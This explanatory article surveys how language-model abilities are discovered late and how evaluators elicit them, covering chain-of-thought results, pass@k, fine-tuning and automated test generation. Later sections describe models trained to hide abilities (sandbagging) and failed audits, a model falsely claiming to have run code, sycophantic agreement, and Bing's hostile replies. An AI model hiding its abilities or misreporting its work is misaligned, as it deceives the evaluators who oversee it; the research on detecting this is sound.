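The middle column suggests that post-training can also make an existing ability easier to bring out. The best score of text-davinci-001 was 47.8%, only slightly above the original's 44.3%, but it needed only one sentence instead of eight worked examples to reach it. Only text-davinci-002 had a much higher best score. Kojima and colleagues ran each few-shot test once, so small differences between the columns mean little. They note that OpenAI had published few details of these models' training data, and nobody outside the company could check how many worked solutions each model had seen.

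Tools can also make it unclear what a model can do by itself. Wei and colleagues used a small program to correct the arithmetic in the models' written solutions. On GSM8K, this raised text-davinci-002's score by less than 3 percentage points, so most of that model's remaining mistakes were not arithmetic errors. On MAWPS, an easier collection, it raised the score of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter Google model, from 19.1% to 42.7%. The higher score measures UL2 with a calculator, so it would be wrong to report it as an ability of UL2 alone.

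### The same tasks with and without written steps

Researchers can compare prompts more cleanly on BIG-Bench Hard than across a series of changing OpenAI models, because they can give one model the same questions with both kinds of prompt. According to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), the best models had already beaten the average human rater on 65% of BIG-bench tasks. Suzgun and colleagues built BIG-Bench Hard in 2022 from 23 of the remaining tasks.

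*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the other selection rules, which excluded tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human scores, and tasks that used a metric other than exact match or multiple choice. Because the selection kept only tasks on which no model had passed the human average, the number of tasks on which direct answers passed it was zero by design.

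Wei and colleagues tested models on two of the 23 tasks. In Date Understanding, the model works out a date from a short description. In Sports Understanding, it judges whether a sentence is plausible, for example one in which the footballer João Moutinho catches a pass in an American football match. Each pair of scores in the table comes from one model given two prompts with solved examples. The prompts differ only in whether the examples include written steps.

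| Model | Dates, direct answer | Dates, with steps | Sports, direct answer | Sports, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 137B | 21.5% | 26.8% | 59.5% | 85.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 43.8% | 52.1% | 69.6% | 82.4% |
| Codex | 49.0% | 64.8% | 71.7% | 98.5% |
| PaLM 540B | 49.0% | 65.3% | 80.5% | 95.4% |

Each model stayed the same between the two tests, so neither size nor training can explain these gains. The prompt also affects which model scores higher. Codex, OpenAI's model for computer code, scored 9 points below PaLM on the sports task when both answered directly, but 3 points above it when both wrote out their reasoning.

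Kojima and colleagues tested a third task from the set, in which people repeatedly swap three objects and the model must say who ends up with which. When it answered directly, text-davinci-002 scored 31.3%, about the same as guessing among three options. With "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, it scored 52.4%. An evaluator who saw only the first score would have had no evidence that the model could do the task.

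Suzgun and colleagues chose tasks on which direct answers had failed, so BIG-Bench Hard does not show how much written steps help in general. On some other tests, written steps reduce accuracy. In Wei and colleagues' results, text-davinci-002's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 79.5% to 73.5%. Kojima and colleagues saw a similar drop when they used their sentence on the same test. Their model sometimes reasoned sensibly but then named several options instead of choosing one.

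### Why did ordinary tests miss it?

Arithmetic was among the first things OpenAI tested in GPT-3, but the test's format was a problem because the model had to answer immediately, without writing out steps. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that having to answer immediately was also part of the reason GPT-3 did little better than guessing on some sections of MMLU.

Wei and colleagues later tested whether the written steps caused the improvement. LaMDA solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems when it answered directly and 14.3% when it wrote steps first. When it gave the answer before the steps, it solved 6.1%. When it wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave it more passes through the network but no useful text to draw on, it solved 6.4%. To improve, the model therefore had to write relevant steps before the answer. The usual format, in which examples went straight from question to answer, discouraged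 this.

Researchers' habits probably also slowed the discovery. Reynolds and McDonell say that people shared successful prompts mainly through blogs and social media, where few reported accuracies. Meanwhile, academic researchers had come to see few-shot prompting as the natural way to test a large model. Kojima and colleagues note that even the original chain-of-thought paper did not report how the models performed without examples.

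Knowing the method does not guarantee success either. Three co-authors on the chain-of-thought paper tried to write prompts that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two failed despite their best efforts, but the third wrote a prompt that solved the task perfectly. Without the third attempt, the paper might have listed reversal as something the model could not do.

### Abilities that nobody thinks to ask about

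Ganguli and colleagues argue more broadly that because a language model accepts any text as input, entire areas of competence can stay unknown until someone happens to ask about them.

To illustrate this, they chose the task of predicting whether a person accused of a crime will reoffend, because it is important, harmful and far from what developers normally test. They emphasise that nobody should use language models for this, and that some critics think no machine learning system should do it.

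The data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and recorded who reoffended within two years. It also included risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses 137 facts about each defendant. The researchers gave Anthropic's language models a few solved examples and a short description of a defendant, then asked them to predict whether the defendant would reoffend. The descriptions came from an earlier experiment with human volunteers.

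Accuracy rose with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, although nobody had built it to assess defendants. COMPAS, a program made for that purpose, was right 66% of the time. The researchers describe both systems as unreliable.

The model also reproduced a racial bias for which COMPAS was already notorious. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend 1.92 times as often as it did for white defendants. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included race. The bias appeared only in models with about 12 billion parameters or more, so tests on smaller models would not have revealed it.

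This experiment is good evidence that a model can have an ability its developers never intended or looked for. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the researchers report only the tasks they chose to try. Anthropic's staff found the ability by testing their own models, so it was not a late discovery in the sense that chain-of-thought prompting was. Ganguli and colleagues still think large models probably have many other undiscovered skills, some of them harmful in less obvious ways.

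AI Dungeon's makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 to tell fantasy stories, but players learned to steer the game onto any subject they liked. In effect, this gave them general access to GPT-3 at a time when OpenAI controlled who could use it. The players found that the game's makers had not removed abilities OpenAI already knew about. For example, KaryoKleptid used the game to get GPT-3 to solve mathematics problems in steps.

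### What OpenAI learned from its users

*Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023), published in The Washington Post, reported remarks by Dario Amodei, an Anthropic co-founder and former vice president of research at OpenAI, at a conference on generative AI in February 2023.

Amodei recalled that OpenAI's staff were surprised during GPT-3's training to find that it could speak Italian and write programs in Python. After the release, they learned from a user's tweet that it could also make websites in JavaScript. He concluded that to discover some of what a model can do, a developer may have to "deploy it to a million people". He worried that a developer could unknowingly make a model that was very good at cyberattacks.

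His account is valuable because he was there and because he describes what a developer did not know, which is rare. Most reports of late discovery establish only when an ability became public. But he was speaking from memory more than two years later, and the article doesn't identify the tweet. OpenAI also already knew that GPT-3 could write Python, which is similar enough to JavaScript that the discovery was less surprising than it may sound. Two of his three examples came to light before release, through OpenAI's own work.

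### Can a developer rule out another surprise?

In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, concludes from the GPT-3 case that no known method of evaluation or analysis can rule out users bringing out an important behaviour that the developers did not know about. Developers therefore have limited knowledge of what a model can do when they decide whether to release it.

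His reason is that failure under one prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. He adds that a single success is not conclusive either, because the model may have memorised that example or the person presenting it may have picked the best of many attempts.

Bowman's claim is about ruling out surprises, but testing can be useful without meeting that demanding standard. He mentions that GPT-4 initially showed skills its developers did not want, including the ability to teach laypeople how to prepare biological weapons, and that OpenAI worked hard to remove them. OpenAI found that danger because it had looked for it. Bowman's argument is stronger for abilities that nobody has thought of, or that appear only under a prompt nobody has invented.

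Bowman also accepts that some failures are real. For example, good-faith attempts to get models of that time to handle negation kept producing errors. Although someone might always find a better prompt, he regards repeated failure under serious effort as a sign of a real weakness, though less reliable than a positive result.

### Is late discovery common?

Much of the argument rests on GPT-3, which is the main example for both Bowman and Amodei. Ganguli and colleagues' example of users getting around a restriction is also a game that ran on GPT-3. In the work on written steps, Reynolds and McDonell, Wei and colleagues, Kojima and colleagues, and the users of 2020 were all studying much the same ability. Counting each of them as a separate discovery would make late discovery seem more common than the evidence warrants.

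The length of the delay depends on what counts as discovery. Users reported the effect in 2020, the year of GPT-3's release, so Bowman dates the discovery to several months after the model became widely available. The general prompt came nine months after the GPT-3 paper, and Kojima and colleagues reported accuracies for the original model about two years after that paper. People noticed the ability fairly quickly but took much longer to establish that it was real and how much difference it made.

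GPT-3 was also unusual because it was the first model of its kind that many people could use. Nobody had much experience prompting such a model, and some simple ideas had not yet been tried. Once researchers knew about chain-of-thought prompting, they could use it on new models from the start, as Google did in the 2022 paper that introduced PaLM. The same surprise is therefore unlikely to happen again, although people could still find other abilities after a model's release.

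PaLM's score on GSM8K rose without any change to the model. Kojima and colleagues report that it solved 12.5% of the problems when asked directly, 43.0% when told to think step by step, and 70.1% with a majority vote over 40 solutions to each problem. Anyone who assumed from the 43.0% score that chain-of-thought prompting had brought out everything PaLM could do would have underestimated it by 27 percentage points.

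Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in early February 2023. Bowman notes that the company had tested the system extensively beforehand. Within about a week, early users had found that the chatbot could become hostile or declare its love for them, and De Vynck and colleagues report that Microsoft was already changing how it handled long conversations. Users had found a tendency that Microsoft did not want, rather than an unexpected ability to solve a problem, but the case supports Ganguli and colleagues' point that unfamiliar inputs can bring out behaviour that testing has missed.

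For newer models, it is often hard to establish that an ability was there at release. A developer may retrain a model, connect it to a search engine or give it a program for running code, while keeping a similar name. If users then report a new ability, it may have been there at release or the developer may have just added it, and the two are easily confused. The Wei and Kojima papers, for example, both present results for text-davinci-002 as results for a version of GPT-3, and only the comparison with the original model shows how much had changed.

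We can't estimate how often abilities are missed before release by counting known cases, because an ability that nobody has found leaves no record, and people rarely publish experiments that found nothing. A fair estimate would require researchers to keep old models available unchanged and retest them whenever someone invents a better prompt, using a wide range of tasks, including ones on which nobody expects an improvement. Kojima and colleagues did a small version of this when they retested the original GPT-3, but only on one set of arithmetic problems.

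## How do evaluators search for abilities that standard tests miss?

To find an ability before the public does, evaluators can take a task the model fails and try other ways to get it to succeed. Researchers call this elicitation. Its methods range from rewriting the prompt, which takes little effort, to training the model further. Evaluators can also look for tasks that nobody has thought of, often by having another model invent them. Many of these searches find nothing, so evaluators also need to judge how strongly a failed search suggests that the model lacks the ability.

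Some kinds of help give the model an ability it didn't have. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model "possesses" an ability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability. If the task is to translate single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not.

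### Better prompts

Chain-of-thought prompting showed how much a longer answer can help, but sometimes a shorter one works better. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with more than 70 billion. Hakim suspected that the large models introduced mistakes by writing too much.

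To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small models and four large ones, with and without a limit on answer length. The limit, which was 50 words for mathematics, raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small models' from 84.4% to 81.3%, so the gap shrank from 44.2 percentage points to 14.8. The large models moved ahead on the problems from GSM8K and from MMLU's science and mathematics subjects. The gap did not narrow on BoolQ, where the model has to combine information from a passage.

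Small models did better on 7.7% of the problems, and short answers fixed only some of these. Part of the gain may come from how Hakim chose the problems. The large models had done unusually badly on them under one prompt, so many other changes to the prompt might have brought their scores closer to normal. Hakim did not try short answers on the 715 problems where large models already did better, and accuracy there might have fallen. Two of the four "large" models had fewer than 70 billion parameters.

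No single prompt suits every task, so a careful evaluator tries several. But keeping only the best score can make lucky guesses look like ability. A model that guesses on 100 yes-or-no questions will average 50%, but its best score across 20 unrelated prompts will typically be about 59%. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of problems and measuring accuracy on another.

A prompt can also fail because the model refuses to help. For dangerous tasks, developers often test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists prompting such a model and fine-tuning on the task as two common methods of elicitation. Prompting is convenient because developers can use one helpful-only model for many tests.

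### Many attempts

A model that usually fails may still succeed occasionally. If it has the same chance p of solving a problem on every try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try would solve it at least once in 32 tries 48% of the time. Researchers call the share of problems solved within k tries pass@k.

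*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared the share of terminal tasks that models solve in one try with the share they solve at least once in 32 tries. In these tasks, a model operates a computer by typing commands, for example to repair a program or set up a service. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, solved 42% of the tasks on one benchmark in one try and 85% in 32. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, solved 72.8% in one try and 92% in 32.

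If Qwen had had a 42% chance on every task, 32 tries would have solved practically all of them. The tasks must therefore have differed in difficulty, and the model had little or no chance on some of them. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that when the chances vary, applying the formula to the average chance gives an upper limit on the share of tasks solved. In the most extreme case, a model always solves 42% of the tasks and never solves the rest, so further tries add nothing. Progress can also require many more tries. If the share of unsolved problems falls as a power law with an exponent of 0.5, halving it takes four times as many.

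Someone still has to recognise the successful attempt. Suvarna and colleagues gave three models Qwen's 32 attempts at each task and had each model pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. GLM-5.2 chose correctly on 64.6% of the tasks and Qwen itself on 54.2%. Random choice would have been right on 42%, and perfect choice on 85%. On one task, Qwen rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, although only one had succeeded.

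A programmer can run each attempt and keep the one that works, and so can someone trying to break into a computer. For them, an ability that appears once in 32 tries may be nearly as useful as a reliable one. However, counting any success among many tries makes no sense for multiple-choice tests, because 32 random guesses at a four-option question will almost always include the right answer.

### Tools, and what an improvement is worth

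Tools such as calculators, search engines and web browsers let a model do things it cannot do alone. Evaluators have good reason to test models with these tools, because users will connect models to them. If a model gets a sum right using a calculator, this shows at least that it can recognise when it needs a calculation and enter the right numbers.

It is hard to compare a tool that adds ten points on a mathematics test with a prompt that adds five on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such gains into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 30%, and 45% with a calculator. If a model without the calculator would need compute C′ to reach 45%, then

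compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the calculator helped as much, on that test, as training with five times the compute. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results, without running experiments, and could often calculate only a minimum gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to several tools, beat GPT-3 on some tests. GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

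| Method | Tested on | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE | More than 26 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Many benchmarks | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Toolformer | Facts, mathematics, dates | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, which uses a web browser | Factual questions | More than 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
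| Best-rated of 100 solutions | Mathematics | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| LATS, which runs a model as an agent | Programming | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |

These figures should not be multiplied together or applied to other tasks. Few-shot prompting helped less on other benchmarks than on SuperGLUE, and a calculator doesn't improve a model's French. The measure also exaggerates improvements on tests where compute makes little difference. If ten times the compute raises a score by only two points, a prompt that adds two points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Davidson and colleagues have limited confidence in any single estimate, but more confidence in the overall pattern that cheap methods can match a large increase in training compute.

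### Fine-tuning: revealing or teaching?

Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that no known prompt elicits, but it can also teach the model something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that accuracy can't distinguish these cases. A model with a dormant ability and a model without it may both score zero before fine-tuning and 80% after it.

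Whether a model already has an ability matters for safety, because someone with a few examples and little computing power may be able to bring out an existing one. Teaching the model a new ability usually takes more of both. Donoway and colleagues therefore measure how much information the model absorbs during fine-tuning.

Their measure uses cross-entropy loss with logarithms to base 2, so a probability of one half for the right answer counts as 1 bit. Excess description length, or EDL, is

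EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓ₁ is the loss on the first training example just before the model learns from it, ℓ₂ is the same for the second, and so on. L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Subtracting n × L removes the part of the loss that training never eliminated.

Suppose one model has losses of 3.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 bits on four examples and ends with a loss of 0.2. Its EDL is 4.0 − 0.8 = 3.2 bits. Another model needs 1,000 examples to reach the same final loss, and its loss on them averages 1.0 bits. Its EDL is 1,000 − 200 = 800 bits. The small EDL suggests that the examples mostly showed the first model which of its abilities to use, while the large EDL suggests that the second model learned the task from the examples.

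In experiments on several model families, *Bits That Count* found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Sometimes a few bits from a single example were enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited how many parameters fine-tuning could change and found that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Because so few parameters can hold little new knowledge, the model probably had much of the ability already. A quick improvement can also come from learning the answer format, which Donoway and colleagues treat separately from learning the task.

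Evaluators can also let a model attempt each problem many times. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) compares how many problems a model can solve within 256 tries before and after reinforcement learning. If accuracy on a single try rises but the 256-try score stays the same, training has probably made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If the 256-try score also rises, the trained model can solve problems that it couldn't solve within 256 tries before. The 256-try score can also fall, which means the trained model can no longer solve some problems within that limit.

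### Testing the methods on hidden abilities

Evaluators don't normally know whether elicitation has found all of a model's abilities, because they don't know which abilities it has. Researchers get around this by training a model to hide an ability that they know it has. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise answered like a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

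Fine-tuning worked well with good examples. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Training on examples from one subject usually recovered performance on the others too.

Poor examples were much less effective. When the solutions came from a weaker model, the locked models did better than that model but often stayed far below their true level, regardless of the number of examples. This is a problem for evaluators if a model becomes better at a task than anyone who could write examples for it. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude model, and they think this weakens the test's conclusions.

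When the researchers could check answers but had no good examples to train on, they used reinforcement learning. This often recovered most of the ability, but only if the locked model sometimes gave a correct answer that training could reward. It worked less well on mathematics, where the weakest locked models almost never answered correctly.

Hofstätter and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), they found that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities but that activation steering failed. Steering changes a model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its parameters. But the newer paper reports that a different form of steering matched fine-tuning on eleven locked models, so the earlier failure seems to have come from the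 version of steering used rather than from steering in general.

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. The other team spent up to 160 person-hours studying the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. It classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three that hid nothing. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

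Yet fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test fully restored the performance of both models that were hiding abilities. The team struggled because the same training sometimes improved models that weren't hiding anything, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been. An evaluator who only wants to know how well a model can do the task doesn't need to know whether it was hiding abilities. Training on other tasks did not work.

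In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviours that a model can produce but rarely does, such as claiming to have run a computer program when it has not. Any model will learn this with enough training, so they changed only a small share of the trainable parameters and checked which behaviours the model picked up easily. An earlier search of many prompts had found one of Alibaba's Qwen models making such false claims. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, the model's score for this behaviour reached 64% of its score after unrestricted fine-tuning. For two behaviours that the earlier search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, it reached 0%.

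With this method, an evaluator can find a behaviour without knowing what triggers it, but has to suspect the behaviour and supply examples. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method gives false positives or false negatives.

This evidence comes mainly from models that researchers altered on purpose. An ability that nobody hid deliberately may be harder to bring out. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models trained from the start to hide an ability needed two to four times as many examples to reveal it as models that had learned to hide it later. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that most earlier studies checked whether an altered model showed the intended behaviour, but few checked whether it otherwise still resembled an ordinary model. If the alteration damaged the model, the results may not apply to undamaged ones.

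### Letting a model invent the tests

Elicitation can reveal an ability only if someone has set a task that tests for it. Writing tests by hand is slow, and benchmarks leave whole areas uncovered, so researchers have started using language models to write tests. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used such tests to look for unwanted behaviour. As Bowman recounts, they found that models tended to agree with users' stated opinions. Models were also more likely to endorse common misconceptions when the user seemed less educated, so a model that can give the right answer might not give it to every user.

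The quality of model-written tests varies. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), volunteers rated model-written questions about what people believe and want higher than crowd-sourced questions, and at least as high as expert-written ones. But *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking* found many faults in the Perez dataset, including poor questions and invented content. The dataset's human-written questions also had problems.

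Perez and colleagues chose the subject, and the model wrote the questions. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates more of this process. A researcher names a behaviour, and the tool generates many situations to measure how often that behaviour occurs. Anthropic also has a more exploratory tool, Petri, which holds long conversations with a model and scores them for many behaviours at once.

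In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) let a model choose what to test as well. They call this model the scientist and the model it tests the subject, though the same model can be both. The process starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. The scientist receives a random selection from the archive and proposes a new kind of task, written as a small program with instructions, two or more specific problems and a way to score the answers. It then checks the program for errors and adjusts the difficulty according to how easily the subject solves the problems.

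Next, the system finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist judges whether the new one is different enough to be interesting. If so, the subject attempts it several times, writing out its reasoning. Consistent success counts as a discovered ability and consistent failure as a discovered weakness. Either way, the task goes into the archive and can influence later proposals.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks for about 10 cents each. The tasks included logic puzzles, programming, legal questions and creative writing. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue riddle that the researchers could not find online, but it failed a simple exercise that required reversing the words of a sentence, capitalising them and replacing "dog" with "cat". About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end of the search.

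The choice of scientist model affects which abilities are found. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new tasks, many of them stranger, such as designing a language for creatures that navigate by echoes. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientist models. Their experiments covered only single exchanges in text, so they would have missed abilities that appear when a model works as an agent.

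A discovery can be false because the task makes no sense or because the scoring is wrong. If a task has one right answer, a program can check it. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), which builds on this system, requires the scoring program for mathematics and coding tasks to compute the answer itself. Open-ended tasks need a judge, and Lu and colleagues used GPT-4o.

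Human volunteers then checked the results. They considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, which would leave about 100 faulty ones among the 1,330. Their judgments of the answers mostly matched the automatic scores, with an F1 score of 0.86 (1 would be perfect agreement). When the two disagreed, the automatic score was more often too high than too low. Agreement was lowest on very difficult tasks, where a surprising new ability would be most likely to appear.

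Evaluators can mistake a wrong answer for a new ability, as happened with one of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight. GPT-4o had to identify a solid object from descriptions of its front, side and top. The front view was a square 4 units high with a triangle 3 units high on top, which makes 7 units, but the side view was only 5 units high, so no object fits both. GPT-4o answered that it was a pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5, and Lu and colleagues present this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. Before reporting a new ability, an evaluator should therefore solve some of the problems independently and test the model on fresh versions of them.

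### What does it mean when a search finds nothing?

Suppose an evaluator runs 300 random trials and the model fails every one. If its true success rate is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a model fails all 300 trials of a task, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 1%. A model with a higher rate would succeed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 30 failures give a limit of about 10%, and no number of failures can bring it to zero.

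This result applies only to the kind of prompt the evaluator sampled. Three hundred trials that ask for an immediate answer without tools don't show how the model would do if it wrote out its working or had a web browser. If the evaluator wrote 30 prompts and ran each one ten times, and success depends mainly on the wording, the evidence is closer to 30 trials than 300. If the scoring also misses half of all successes, the limit doubles.

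Even a valid limit of 1% may not be reassuring. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests would pass a test of 300 trials 99.97% of the time. After release, a million similar requests would have a 63% chance of producing at least one such answer, and popular models handle far more requests than that.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a small test by measuring how close each prompt comes to producing the behaviour. A prompt that fails once may still have a small chance of working, which researchers can estimate from repeated attempts or from the model's own probabilities. In a larger set of prompts, the most effective one will usually have a higher chance. Jones and colleagues found that this maximum rises in a regular way. If the best prompt out of n has a chance Q of working, then

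−ln(−ln Q) = a × ln n + b

where a and b are constants that they fit to the ten most effective prompts in the test.

For example, suppose that the best prompt in 100 works once in a million tries, and the best in 1,000 works once in 10,000. Written as a power of ten, the success rate has gone from an exponent of −6 to −4, which is a third smaller. The formula predicts that the exponent will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The best prompt in 10,000 would then work about 0.2% of the time, and the best in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. An evaluator could foresee this risk even if no prompt in the test had produced the behaviour in an ordinary trial.

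Jones and colleagues tested this method on prompts asking for dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 900 prompts to forecast how effective the most effective of 90,000 would be, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are accurate enough to help judge whether a risk is negligible, but too rough for much else. The method also assumes that later prompts are of the same kind as those in the test.

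### Preparing for abilities found later

Developers use tests for dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so an ability discovered after release can undermine that decision. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune a model on examples of the test itself before they trust a low score. Fine-tuning helps find abilities that existing methods can bring out, but people will keep inventing new prompts and tools after release that may bring out others.

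Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer to allow for later improvements to a model. A developer would introduce safeguards while its model is still somewhat below the level it considers dangerous. For example, if the developer expects later improvements to help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, it could introduce them when its model performs as well as one trained with a fifth of the compute of a dangerous model. The size of the buffer would be partly guesswork, because nobody knows how much several improvements add when combined, or whether they help larger models more.

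The right test also depends on what users can do with the model. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of having an ability covers only what prompts can bring out, which suits a model used through a company's website. Anyone who can download a model's weights can also fine-tune it, often using less than 1% of the original training compute. Evaluators of such a model need to include fine-tuning in their tests before release, because the developer cannot add safeguards to copies already downloaded.
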